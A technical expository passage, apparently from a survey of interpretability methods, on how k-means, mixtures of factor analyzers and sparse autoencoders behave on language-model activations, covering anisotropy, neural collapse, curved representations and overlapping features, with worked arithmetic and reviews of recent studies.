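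### Rescaling and what it costs

**Standardising** divides each centred coordinate by its standard deviation, so that all coordinates have variance 1. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, this reduces the largest coordinate's share of the expected squared distance from 71% to 0.02%. Timkey and van Schijndel found that after standardising, cosine similarity matched human judgements of word similarity better, and the later layers no longer seemed much worse than the earlier ones.

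Standardising also solves the earlier problem of the two elongated bands. The variance along x falls from 100 to 1, and the variance along y, which includes the gap between the bands, falls from 10 to 1. Separating the bands now reduces the within-cluster variance by 0.9, while the vertical cut reduces it by 0.64, so the correct partition has the lower k-means objective.

But a coordinate can have a large variance because it separates real groups. Suppose one coordinate contains two equal groups that are 10 apart, each with standard deviation 1, and 100 other coordinates contain only noise with standard deviation 0.1. The difference between the groups makes up 93% of the total variance before standardising and 1% afterwards. Separating the groups would still lower the k-means objective slightly more than splitting the data along any one noise coordinate. But if two noise coordinates had a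 correlation above about 0.5, splitting along their shared direction would lower it more.

**Whitening** goes further and removes correlations as well. It replaces each activation x with

z = Σ^(−1/2) (x − μ)

where μ is the mean and Σ the covariance of all the data, so that the result has variance 1 in every direction. This limits how far apart groups can be. If two equal groups have centres D apart and variance s² along the line between them, their distance after whitening is

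D / √(s² + D²/4)

which is always less than 2. In BERT's 768 dimensions, the gap adds at most 4 to a typical squared distance of 1,536. Methods that rely on nearest neighbours can easily lose the groups among directions that contain only noise, however distinct the groups were originally. Whitening also requires an estimate of the full covariance. It stretches the directions with the least variance the most, and with few data points those directions are the hardest to estimate.

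**Removing the top principal components** leaves the other directions unchanged. Parupudi tested this on seven datasets of text pairs labeled for similarity, paraphrase or logical implication. In the nine models with the most concentrated variance, removing ten components raised the average rank correlation between cosine and the labels from 0.32 to 0.42. In the other ten models, it lowered the average correlation by 0.014, because the top components contained useful information. The risk of losing such information is greater for clustering. In the example with two groups and 100 noise coordinates, the first principal component is the direction that separates the groups, so removing it eliminates the separation.

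**Changing the distance** keeps every coordinate but reduces the influence of extreme values. Manhattan distance adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones. In the 4,096-coordinate example, the large coordinate would contribute 2.4% of the expected distance instead of 71%, but would still account for 71% of the variation between pairs. Comparing only the rank order of the coordinates limits its influence further. In Parupudi's nine concentrated models, the rank-based measure beat cosine by 0.053 on average and Manhattan distance by 0.028. In the other ten, neither helped. These tests compared pairs of texts, and better pairwise similarities do not guarantee better clusters.

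### Keeping only the components with most variance

Researchers often reduce the dimension of activations before clustering by keeping only the principal components that together explain, say, 98% of the variance. This speeds up the computation and can remove much of the noise when it is spread thinly over many directions. But it keeps the high-variance directions, which the other remedies try to weaken.

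The number of principal components needed to reach a fixed share of the variance can change abruptly when the scale of one coordinate changes. In the example with 4,096 coordinates, reaching 98% of the variance takes 3,815 components. If the large coordinate had variance 100,000 instead of 1,000, one component would be enough, even with the other 4,095 coordinates unchanged.

*A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) found this kind of collapse in real models. It compared four measures of how far a model uses the same representations for different languages, using 21 models and parallel sentences in ten languages. One measure, λ, keeps enough components to retain 98% of the variance, with at least two components, and fits one Gaussian to each language's tokens. It then calculates the share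 of tokens that are more probable under another language's Gaussian than under their own language's. When this share is high, the languages seem to share one region of the space.

In every model with a high λ, the procedure had kept just two components, out of 1,024 to 5,120 dimensions, at the layer where λ peaked. Two was the minimum allowed, so one might have been enough. Lowering the threshold to 90% did not change this pattern. To see what the procedure had discarded, the researchers trained classifiers to identify the language of a sentence. At the layers with high λ, accuracy was at chance using the kept components and 96–99% using the discarded ones.

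So the high scores do not show that the languages had merged. If the two components contain no information about language, the ten Gaussians are almost identical, and a token's own language should score highest about one time in ten. That alone would make λ about 0.9, close to the measured values of 0.90 for Qwen3-8B and 0.89 for SmolLM3-3B. Massive activations could explain why so few components held nearly all the variance, but this is an inference, not a result of the study.

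The measure also failed in the opposite direction. XGLM-4.5B, a multilingual model, and OPT-6.7B, a mainly English one, both had a λ of 0.03 and kept thousands of components. Yet when the researchers trained the models on tasks in English and tested them in other languages, XGLM scored 0.55 and OPT 0.41. XGLM came close to BLOOM-7.1B, which scored 0.60 and had a λ of 0.79.

A measure based on nearest neighbours in the full space tracked performance across languages much better than λ did, with a rank correlation of 0.90 compared with 0.52. It counts the languages among each token's five nearest neighbours by cosine. Centring the activations changed its scores by only 0.003 on average, so the shared offset had little effect on them here. The correlation does not validate it as a measure of shared representations, because performance across languages also depends on other things, such as the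 training data.

### Whether anisotropy harms clustering

Anisotropy need not be a problem. According to Holmström and colleagues, *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?* (Ait-Saada and Nadif, 2023), a case study on text clustering, found that anisotropy had little effect on how well sentence representations work for clustering. *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) also cites the study as evidence that making the spread more even does not necessarily improve clusters, although it tends to help when comparing or retrieving texts.

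The arithmetic above suggests why. A high average cosine between random activations may reflect only a shared offset, which doesn't affect k-means. Separate groups are also enough to make the variance uneven, so forcing it to be even makes the groups harder to tell apart.

Anisotropy is also not a sign of a poor model. In the multilingual comparison, the families that transferred best between languages, Qwen3 and SmolLM3, were also the most anisotropic, with average cosines of 0.99 between random activations. For *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models with different settings and found that no geometric measure they tried reliably predicted performance. The measures mostly reflected choices such as batch size. Their main analysis was of the matrix that turns final activations into predictions,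 so it is only indirect evidence about activations in middle layers.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different claims. Ait-Saada and Nadif found that clustering can still work on anisotropic text representations. The multilingual comparison shows that a particular pipeline can discard the information it is supposed to measure. Both results are compatible with trusting clusters that match independent labels, even when the activations are highly anisotropic. Neither justifies concluding that a model ignores a distinction because it is missing from the leading components, or that two inputs mean the same thing because their cosine similarity is 0.99.

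A researcher can check how much a result depends on scale by reporting the largest coordinate's share of the variance and clustering the data again without the dominant directions. If the two partitions have a high adjusted Rand index, those directions did not create the groups. If the index is low, the groups may still be real, but the researcher has to find out what the dominant directions encode. Clustering null data with the same covariance can help show whether uneven variance alone would have produced similar clusters.

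## Elongated, multi-dimensional and curved groups

Some networks do form the round, tight and evenly spaced groups that suit k-means. The clearest case is the last layer of an image classifier that goes on training after it already classifies nearly all its training images correctly. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied three types of network on seven image datasets with equal numbers of images per class. As training went on, the activations of the training images changed in four ways:

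- The activations of each class shrank towards the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the mean of all activations, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another. With C classes, the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1), which puts ten classes 96° apart.
- The weight vectors with which the network scores the classes lined up with the class means.
- The network's decisions came to match a simple rule that picks the class with the nearest mean.

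Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. K-means is very unlikely to fail on such data, because the groups are tiny compared with the gaps between them and the network classifies each input by its nearest class mean, which is the same rule k-means uses to assign points to clusters.

Even when an image classifier's activations collapse into tight groups on the training images, they may not do so on test images, as *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows. This matters because interpretability researchers often work with inputs the network has not seen. A collapsed group can also contain smaller ones. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of an image dataset into five labels of two classes each and trained a network on those labels until convergence. The activations seemed to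 collapse into five groups, but clustering the small variation left within them recovered the original ten classes.

Language models are much further from this ideal. Predicting the next token is also a classification task, with one class per token, but Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, point out that it violates all four of the usual conditions for neural collapse:

- The number of classes should be at most d + 1, but Llama 3.1 8B has about 128,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions.
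- The classes should be equally common, but some tokens are far more frequent than others.
- Identical inputs should belong to the same class. In the children's stories that Wu and Papyan used, only three quarters of the texts that open with "Once upon a time" continue with a comma.
- Training should continue well past the point of zero error, which language models never reach.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small models, the largest with 205 million parameters, and found that the spread within classes shrank as models grew and trained for longer. The remaining spread could therefore be incomplete collapse.

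### What the spread within a group contains

Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, argues that the spread is stored information that the model needs. The preprint covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Abrahao took activations from the next-to-last layer and grouped them by the token that comes next in the text, so one class contains every activation that precedes "the". k-means then sorted the class means into ten categories. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

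| Source of variance | 13 models | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Different contexts before the same next token | 79–91% | 69% |
| Different tokens in the same category | 4–13% | 4% |
| Different categories | 4–12% | 28% |

GPT-2 XL is an exception because its class means lie almost on a single line. These shares come from the 500 to 560 most frequent tokens, but the results were much the same with about 25,000 tokens.

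Categories can be well separated even when the difference between them accounts for a small share of the variance. Suppose two equal groups have a total variance of 1, of which the difference between them accounts for 8%. Their centres are then 0.57 apart. If the other 92% is spread evenly over 1,000 directions, each group has a standard deviation of 0.03 in any direction, so the gap is nearly 19 standard deviations wide. If the 92% is spread evenly over just five directions, one of them the line between the centres, the standard deviation along that line is 0.43 and the groups overlap heavily. k-means can fail even when the gap is wide, because a wrong cut gives a lower k-means error than the correct one once a single direction perpendicular to the gap contains more than about 13% of the total variance, by the rule from the two elongated bands.

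Abrahao argues that the spread stores information, starting with a category that has only two tokens, a and b. The model's choice between them depends on u · h, where h is the activation and u is the difference between the vectors that score the two tokens. If every activation in the category were the same, the model would give token a the same probability in every context. For that probability to vary with context, the activations have to differ along u.

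The amount of spread required depends on how much the context matters. Let q be the probability of a given that the next token is a or b, let q̄ be its average, and let I be the information, in nats, that the context provides about the choice. A bound on I gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄)I. Because the slope of the function that turns u · h into a probability is at most 1/4, Var(q) is at most Var(u · h)/16. If u has length at most R and D is the total variance of the activations in the category, Var(u · h) is in turn at most R²D. Together, these steps give

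D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

If the tokens are equally likely overall and the context provides 0.5 of a possible 0.69 nats, the variance must be at least 2/R², so the group cannot collapse to a point. The proof covers only categories with two tokens, and Abrahao leaves the general case as a conjecture.

The bound is loose. In 286 pairs of tokens from real models, the median variance along u was 21 times the required minimum, but the variance was larger for pairs where the choice between the two tokens depended more on context. Abrahao also compared whole categories, using four models and four ways of forming the categories. In all 16 combinations, the token means tended to be more spread out in categories where context gave more information about which token to choose.

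This evidence mostly concerns a part of the activations' spread that makes up 4–13% of the total variance. The spread among contexts before the same next token makes up 79–91% in most models and showed no such relationship. Abrahao suggests that this spread stores context for the rest of the model's prediction. That is plausible, since an activation has to support a choice among all tokens, but the correlations do not show it. These percentages also come from raw variances, so a few directions with very large values can affect them.

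Ten categories account for about a tenth of the variance in these activations, and Abrahao found that artificial data with the same covariance produces categories almost as distinct. In the Pythia models, the categories' share of the variance peaked at 15–21% within the first 512 training steps, later fell to about 6%, and then partly recovered in most model sizes.

### Mixtures of factor analyzers

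A mixture of factor analyzers (MFA) is a Gaussian mixture that keeps the number of quantities to estimate manageable by giving each group only a few long directions plus noise. An activation from group k is

x = μ_k + W_k z + ε

Here μ_k is the group's centroid, and W_k is a matrix with one column for each of R directions. The vector z contains R independent Gaussian numbers with variance 1, which determine how far the activation lies along each direction. The noise ε has its own variance in each coordinate and no correlations. If Ψ is the diagonal matrix of these noise variances, the covariance of the group is

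C_k = W_k W_kᵀ + Ψ

With 768 dimensions and ten directions, W_k has 7,680 entries, while a full covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries. One direction is enough for the two elongated bands, because a single column (9.95, 0) and a noise variance of 1 give a variance of 100 along the band and 1 across it.

The model identifies the subspace of each group, but the individual columns of W_k have no fixed meaning, because rotating them within the space they span leaves the covariance unchanged.

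Like any Gaussian mixture, MFA assigns each point to groups softly, by responsibility, but in practice one responsibility is often close to 1. If two groups have equal shares and equally large covariances, a difference of 20 between a point's scaled squared distances to them makes the nearer group 22,000 times as likely. Differences this large are easy to reach with thousands of dimensions.

*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) fitted MFAs with about 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 groups to two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Each of the 12 mixtures used 100 million activations and had ten directions per group. The researchers set the starting values of μ_k to the centroids from k-means on a sample of 4 million activations, then adjusted all the parameters by gradient descent to increase the likelihood of the data.

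MFA's result depends on where training starts. The average distance between the final centroids was 108 when training started from k-means, 144 when it started from randomly chosen activations and 72 when it started from random noise. Starting from k-means gave the best fit. MFA can correct the shape of a group that k-means has divided badly, but like k-means it can get stuck at a poor division.

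The finished mixtures contained two kinds of groups. Narrow groups covered a single token or fixed pattern. One covered the word "National", and its directions separated uses such as sports leagues and government committees. Broad groups covered a theme, such as film genres, with directions for fantasy or television series. In Gemma, more groups were narrow as the total number of groups increased. In Llama, most remained broad even with 32,000 groups. The same method can therefore sort mainly by word in one model and by topic in another.

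Concepts often extended over several groups. Happiness and surprise, for example, had separate groups within a larger neighbourhood of emotions. The researchers asked a language model to compare each of 670 groups from the mixtures with 8,000 groups with the three groups whose centroids were nearest. At least one neighbour shared the theme in 61% of cases, and all three did in 20%. Some neighbours would share a theme by chance, so a comparison with randomly chosen groups would make these figures easier to interpret. The figures would also look similar if the mixture had divided one continuous region into many patches, and the number of groups would then be a poor guide to the number of concepts.

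### Regions, directions and interventions

Shafran and colleagues used a benchmark for locating variables in activations to test whether the regions affect the model's answers. A method must find the part of the activation that carries a particular variable, and the benchmark checks whether changing that part changes the model's answer as expected. In three of the four tasks, the variable is the continent, language or country of a place. In the fourth, which is multiple-choice, it is the position of the correct answer.

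The table gives accuracy in percent. PCA, SAEs and MFA find their components without labels, but the MFA and SAE tests then used labels to select the relevant ones. The last two columns show supervised methods, one that selects existing coordinates and one that learns a new subspace.

| Model | Task | PCA | SAE | MFA | Selected coordinates | Learned subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 69.7 | 84.2 |
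| | Language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 69.7 |
| | Country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 65.0 | 67.7 |
| | Multiple choice | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 82.1 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 78.1 | 81.1 |
| | Language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 63.1 | 69.1 |
| | Country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 60.4 | 64.1 |
| | Multiple choice | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 75.0 | 91.7 |

MFA beat the SAEs on every task. However, the researchers fitted new, small mixtures (at most 250 groups) to the benchmark's own training examples, which probably gave MFA an advantage over large general-purpose SAEs. The table also shows scores from the best layer and settings for each task. On multiple choice in Gemma, MFA scored 80% in layer 17 but only 36% in the layer before it.

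Two further tests show which parts of the mixture were necessary. When the researchers used only the centroids in Gemma, accuracy stayed at 86%, 64% and 59% on the continent, language and country tasks, but fell from 80% to 39% on multiple choice. The position of the correct answer was therefore mostly visible as variation within regions, which cluster labels alone would discard. A single factor analyzer, which has directions but no separate groups, matched the mixture on the three tasks about places but scored only 35% on multiple choice. Both the groups and their internal directions were thus necessary for multiple choice, while either alone was enough for the other tasks. This makes success on the tasks about places weak evidence that the model stores such facts in separate regions.

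The centroids were also useful for steering, which means changing what a model writes by changing its activations. Shafran and colleagues moved activations partway towards a centroid and scored the resulting text for fluency and for how well it expressed the group's theme. In Gemma, the median score for centroids was about twice that for SAE entries. Naming the concept in the prompt worked better than either.

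### Comparing MFA with SAEs

For each method, Shafran and colleagues took 50 activations, split each one into the parts that the method uses to reconstruct it, and measured what share of the parts' total length came from interpretable parts. The average was 0.96 for MFA and 0.29 for SAEs, but these numbers can't be compared directly because the researchers judged the two methods differently.

An MFA reconstruction of an activation has two parts, a centroid and a position within the group. The centroid counted as interpretable if the group's most typical contexts had a recognisable theme. Graduate students judged the position by comparing the ten activations nearest to it in the group's subspace with the ten farthest away. The position counted as interpretable if the activation and its neighbours shared a clear concept that was absent or much weaker in the distant activations.

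An SAE reconstruction has many parts, one for each active entry. Here a language model used an existing description of each entry to judge whether the entry was relevant to the token and its context. An entry with a poor description could fail even if the texts that activate it had an obvious theme. MFA's position within a group was not checked against a description written in advance. The near and far activations are also easy to tell apart, because any direction that varies smoothly with meaning will tend to have similar texts close together and different ones far apart.

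Weighting by length also favours MFA. Suppose a centroid has length 10, mostly because of an offset that all activations share, and the position within the group adds a vector of length 2. A readable centroid then guarantees a score of 10/12, or 0.83, even if the position is meaningless. SAEs usually put a shared offset in the bias vector b, which the score leaves out. A fairer comparison would subtract the shared offset first and apply the neighbour test to both methods. Until then, the result supports the claim that MFA gives short, readable descriptions, but not that it is three times as interpretable as an SAE.

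The comparison is less one-sided on reconstruction error. Shafran and colleagues write that SAEs had the lower error in all settings, but in their figures MFA had the lower error in four of the twelve, including all three mixtures for layer 8 of Llama. k-means with the same number of groups had 1.3 to 1.5 times the error of MFA, so adding ten directions to each group removed only about a quarter to a third of the k-means error. The groups are not round, but most of the variation within them lies outside those ten directions.

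### Points on a circle

MFA still assumes that the data come from separate groups. If a model represents a continuous quantity along a curve, there may be no such groups, as when the points are spread evenly around a circle of radius r.

*Uniform distributions on curves and quantization* (2018) and *Conditional Optimal Sets and the Quantization Coefficients for Some Uniform Distributions* (2024) show that the best k-means solution cuts the circle of radius r into k equal arcs. Each arc extends an angle α = π/k to either side of its midpoint. A point at angle θ from the midpoint lies r cos θ from the centre of the circle, measured along the line from the centre to the midpoint. Averaging this from −α to α gives r sin α / α. The sideways offsets cancel, so this is also the centroid's distance from the centre.

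The mean squared distance from the points of a cluster to their centroid equals their mean squared length minus the squared length of the centroid. Every point on the circle has length r, so the error per point is

r² − (r sin α / α)² = r²(1 − (sin(π/k) / (π/k))²)

| Number of clusters | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 | 12 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error as a share of r² | 59% | 32% | 19% | 6.5% | 2.3% | 0.8% |

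Seven clusters explain 93.5% of the variance, and the error falls smoothly, roughly in proportion to 1/k², so no value of k stands out.

Rotating all the cluster boundaries around the circle by the same angle leaves the error unchanged, so there are infinitely many best partitions. In a real sample, the one the algorithm returns depends on small irregularities or the random starting centroids. The boundaries therefore give no information about the quantity the circle represents. Two almost identical points can end up in different clusters, while points at opposite ends of an arc share one.

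Repeating the analysis may not reveal the problem. If two runs each return a best partition into seven arcs, and one is rotated at random relative to the other, their adjusted Rand index averages 0.61 and never falls below 0.42. A researcher who expected a score near 0 in the absence of real groups could take this as moderate support for seven categories. Repetition is even less likely to reveal the problem when points are spread evenly along a straight segment. The segment has only one best partition, into k equal pieces, so runs that find it would agree perfectly on boundaries that are just as arbitrary.

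MFA describes the circle better than k-means but still cuts it into pieces. With seven groups and one direction per group, the error left by the arc's curvature is about 0.09% of r², roughly 1/75 of the k-means error. Neighbouring pieces represent similar values, but the boundaries between them are no more meaningful than with k-means. The improvement is much smaller in real language models, which suggests that clean arcs of this kind account for little of the variation within the groups found there.

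### Seven groups on the same circle

If the points instead form seven tight groups equally spaced around the circle, one for each day of the week, k-means with seven clusters has a clear best answer, and its boundaries fall in real gaps. Suppose each group has a standard deviation of 0.05r in each dimension. The correct partition then has an error of 0.005r² per point. Rotating the boundaries by half the distance between groups makes them cut through every group and raises the error to about 0.16r².

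The cluster labels do not show that Tuesday comes between Monday and Wednesday, because the algorithm numbers its clusters arbitrarily. The centroid positions still preserve the order. Centroids are 0.87r apart for neighbouring days, 1.56r for days two steps apart and 1.95r for days three steps apart.

A tree does not preserve the order either. Ward's method joins the nearest pairs first, but all neighbouring days are equally far apart, so noise determines which pairs it joins. It might join Monday with Tuesday, Wednesday with Thursday, and Friday with Saturday, leaving Sunday until later. Slightly different noise would leave a different day. The resulting tree suggests a hierarchy of days that the circle does not contain.

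### Curved representations in language models

Language models seem to represent some quantities along curves. Engels and colleagues found circles through SAEs, and Bhalla and colleagues looked for curved shapes directly in layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote sentence templates in which a single quantity varied, collected the activations, and plotted them along their main principal components. The days of the week formed a cycle. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. The activations for ages, temperatures and years also varied smoothly, with similar values close together.

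Bhalla and colleagues also list work from other groups in 2025 and 2026. Some of these studies found periodic quantities on circles. Others found quantities without a natural end on an open line, including *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), which studied the geometry of a counting task. Other studies found that activations can take on the shape of a graph described in the model's prompt.

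A quantity that varies along a line, such as temperature, can still be represented as a curve. Suppose the activations for 10° and 20° are 1 unit apart, as are those for 20° and 30°. On a straight line, 10° and 30° would be 2 units apart. If they are only 1.41 units apart, because the model encodes that the temperatures differ but not by how much, the path turns at a right angle at 20°. Whenever distance grows more slowly than the difference in value, the representation bends. A single direction then can't fully describe the quantity, although it may still put the values in the right order.

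To test whether the model uses these shapes, Bhalla and colleagues gradually moved activations from one centroid to another, such as from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the relevant answers changed smoothly, and so did the model's descriptions of colours and temperatures. This shows that the positions affect behaviour, but it is weaker evidence for a curve, since a network's output usually changes smoothly between any two nearby activations. A stronger test would move activations from Wednesday to Saturday along the curve, and check that Thursday and Friday become likely in turn and that a straight path does not have the same effect.

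The researchers treat "manifold" as a working assumption and leave open whether real representations meet the strict mathematical definition. Their templates vary one quantity at a time, which makes a curve easier to see than in ordinary text, where many properties change at once.

The choice of inputs can also make a continuous representation look discrete. If a researcher uses only the temperatures 0°, 10°, 20° and 30°, each in many sentences, the activations may form four tight clusters. The gaps between them would come from the temperatures missing from the prompts. Adding sentences about 5°, 15° and 25° would show whether their activations fall in the gaps.

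## Overlapping groups: many features in one activation

A word can be French, legal, plural and the start of a sentence at once. If features are directions that add together, the word's activation is a sum with one term for each feature. The sets of French words and legal words share many members, so no partition can contain both sets as clusters.

Suppose an activation is a sum of ten features, each present or absent independently of the others:

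x = s₁a₁w₁ + s₂a₂w₂ + … + s₁₀a₁₀w₁₀

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, aᵢ is its strength, and the directions wᵢ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The ten features have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. A clustering that cleanly separates m of the features needs 2ᵐ clusters, so the 1,000 clusters that Dalvi and colleagues used for BERT would be too few for all ten. A researcher with 1,024 clusters would still have to notice that they are combinations of only ten features.

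With two clusters, k-means can follow only one feature. If feature i is present in a share pᵢ of the inputs, the variance along its direction is

pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)aᵢ²

Splitting the data by whether feature i is present reduces the k-means error per point by exactly this amount. The best two-way split follows the feature with the largest value, because two clusters reduce the variance only along the line through their centroids, and the variance along any such line is a weighted average of the ten values.

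A feature that is present in half of the inputs at strength 1 has a variance of 0.25. One that is present in 5% of inputs at strength 2 has a variance of 0.19, and one that is present in 1% would need a strength slightly above 5 to exceed 0.25. Variance does not measure how interesting a feature is or how much the model relies on it. If nine features each have a variance of 0.25 and a tenth has 0.36, the two clusters separate inputs by whether the tenth is present, even though it accounts for only 14% of the total variance. The other nine are equally common in both clusters, so the clusters do not reveal them.

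Features in real activations are often correlated, so two weaker features can together outweigh a stronger one. If two features that score 0.25 each always occur together, splitting by the pair removes 0.5, and the resulting cluster would look like a single concept.

The difference between the two centroids can still be useful. In the example, it equals aᵢwᵢ, the direction and strength of the winning feature. But each centroid on its own also contains the average amount of the nine other features, so adding a centroid to an activation to strengthen one concept also adds some of those features.

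### From one active entry to several

K-means is a special case of dictionary learning, the problem that SAEs also try to solve. Dictionary learning looks for a matrix D, whose columns are the dictionary entries, and a list of coefficients z for each activation that together make

Σ ‖x − Dz‖²

small while z stays sparse. If every z must contain a single 1 and zeros everywhere else, Dz is just one column of D. The best column for a set of points is their mean, so the sum becomes the k-means objective J. K-means is therefore dictionary learning with exactly one active entry and a coefficient of one.

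| Method | Active entries | Coefficients | Further restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | one | 1 | none |
| One entry with free strength | one | any positive number | none |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | any number | zero or positive | data and dictionary contain no negative numbers |
| Sparse autoencoder | a few | zero or positive | one encoder layer computes the coefficients |

Freeing the coefficient turns each cluster into a ray from the origin, but each word would still have only one label.

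Soft assignment does not represent membership of several groups, because a responsibility is the probability that a point came from one group rather than the others. Take a Gaussian mixture with two equally common, equally wide round groups, centred at (1, 0) for French alone and (0, 1) for legal alone. A word with both features lies at (1, 1), equally far from the two centres, so each group gets a responsibility of 50%. A word with neither feature lies at (0, 0) and also gets 50% for each. The two words also have the same probability under the model, so the model's output does not distinguish them.

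Non-negative matrix factorisation does distinguish the two words, because its coefficients don't have to sum to one. It gives the first word coefficients of 1 and 1, and the second 0 and 0. It suits layers whose outputs are never negative, but not the residual stream, which contains negative numbers. It can also merge features that always occur together, since nothing in the data separates them.

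SAEs allow negative numbers in the data and the dictionary, and more dictionary entries than dimensions, but only a few entries can be active at once. The usual sparsity penalty can partly undo the benefit of representing overlapping groups separately, because it favours an extra entry between two directions that often fire together. If French legal words are common, the SAE may learn an entry for the combination, much as k-means would give it a cluster.

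### What each SAE design looks for

The design of the encoder also limits which concepts an SAE can find. Hindupur and colleagues tested this on several kinds of artificial data, including a set of two-dimensional Gaussian clusters, some far from the origin and some nearer to it. A straight line could separate a far cluster from all the rest, but not a near one. The standard encoder, which uses ReLU, the function max(0, ·), and a variant with a learned threshold both had entries that matched a far cluster perfectly (an F1 score of 1). For a near cluster, their best entries scored at most 0.5.

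A second dataset had five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions respectively. A Top-K SAE, which keeps a fixed number k of active entries, explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. Any single value of k was therefore too small for some clusters or larger than others needed.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE for such data, called SpaDE. Its encoder measures the squared distance from the activation to each of a set of learned points, called prototypes, and converts these distances into non-negative coefficients that sum to one. Nearer prototypes get larger coefficients, and distant ones get zero. SpaDE scored 1 on both the near and the far cluster. Its entries were also the best match for parts of speech in a small language model trained on an artificial grammar, and for classes of photographs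 in an image model.

SpaDE is closer to k-means than to an ordinary SAE. If an activation is closer to one prototype than to any other by a large enough margin, that prototype gets a coefficient of 1 and the others get 0, as in k-means. SpaDE blends prototypes only when the margin is small. With prototypes at French alone and legal alone, it would give the words at (1, 1) and (0, 0) the same coefficients, 0.5 and 0.5, as the mixture does. It would need another prototype to distinguish them, and in general one prototype for each combination of features. This weakness did not appear in the tests because they covered only mutually exclusive concepts, a limitation that Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge.

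### Separating concepts with planes

When features overlap, using one flat boundary per feature can work far better than partitioning the activations into clusters. In the ten-feature example, feature i is present exactly when x · wᵢ > aᵢ/2, so ten boundaries replace 1,024 clusters.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, worked out when ReLU entries can separate a concept from everything else. They treat a concept as the set of inputs that have it. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest region that contains them and has no dents or holes. One ReLU entry fires on one side of a plane, so it can separate a concept only if the hull of the concept's points does not touch the hull of all other points. Several entries together can separate more concepts, if an input counts as having the concept only when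 all of them fire. It is then enough that no other points lie inside the concept's hull or arbitrarily close to it.

Superposition can violate both conditions. In the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, a plane can detect feature 1 if only one feature is present at a time, but not if two can be present at once. Features 1 and 3 together produce 0.62 times the direction of feature 2, which lies on the line between "no feature" and "feature 2 alone". No plane can therefore put all inputs with feature 1 on one side and all the others on the other. Features 2 and 5 together produce 0.62 times the direction of feature 1, which lies inside the hull of the inputs with feature 1, so combining several planes fails too. Flat boundaries work in this space only because features are rarely present together.

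Zhang and colleagues tested SAEs on real concepts, using representations of photographs in ten classes and of review sentences labelled with one to five stars. They trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs of many sizes and checked how well the best entries, alone or in combination, matched each of the 15 labels. With ReLU SAEs, combining several entries gave the best score for 13 of the 15 concepts. In one dictionary, for example, the F1 score for tench, a kind of fish, rose from 0.45 with one entry to 0.77 with five.

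The 13 concepts might still be separable with a single plane, despite these scores. In Zhang and colleagues' artificial data, one plane could isolate a concept completely, but one dictionary had no plane in the right place, so its best single entry scored 0.48, while three entries together scored nearly 1. When they compared both kinds of SAE, 12 of the 15 concepts got their best score from a single Top-K entry. A Top-K entry fires only if it ranks among the k strongest, so the region where it fires can be more complicated than one side of a plane. The results therefore reflect which boundaries the SAEs learned more than how the concepts are arranged.

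A linear classifier trained on labelled activations would test the arrangement more directly, but only if the researcher measures its accuracy on new inputs. In 768 dimensions, a hyperplane can divide almost any 769 points into any two groups, so perfect separation of a small sample is no evidence that the activations represent a concept.

Zhang and colleagues also examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using about 169,000 tokens labelled by their first letters. For each letter, they took the most selective entry that fired on at least 70% of the tokens beginning with it. Only 5% of these entries matched their letter closely. The one for "b" also fired on "getBean" and "listBox", and in general the entries seemed to detect a letter near the start of a token rather than the first letter. Because entries can overlap, they can represent concepts that a partition would have to split, but these may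 still differ from the concepts researchers have in mind.

The overlaps between entries can also be meaningful. For example, one entry fired on ancient names and another on outdated words, and the tokens that activated both related to ancient or fossil things. A short description fitted 31% of the examined overlaps well, compared with 1–4% for tokens that activated one entry but not the other. However, some pairs of entries fired together 18 times as often as expected without any recognisable common theme.

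### Searching for truth without labels

The rule about the strongest feature matters most when a researcher is looking for one particular feature. The best-studied case is the search for a representation of truth. A model that has learned to imitate people may repeat their mistakes even if its activations contain the correct answer, and human labels help little on questions that people can't answer. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore tried to find the answers in the activations without any labels.

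Burns and colleagues started from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question they wrote two texts, one ending with "Yes" and one with "No", and recorded the activation of the last token in each. Subtracting one activation from the other should cancel most features of the question, such as its topic and length, because they are the same in both texts. The two texts still differ in their last word and in whether they are true. The last word differs in the same way for every question, so they removed that difference by subtracting the mean of all "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and likewise for "No". The remaining differences should form two clusters, pointing one way when the correct answer is yes and the opposite way when it is no.

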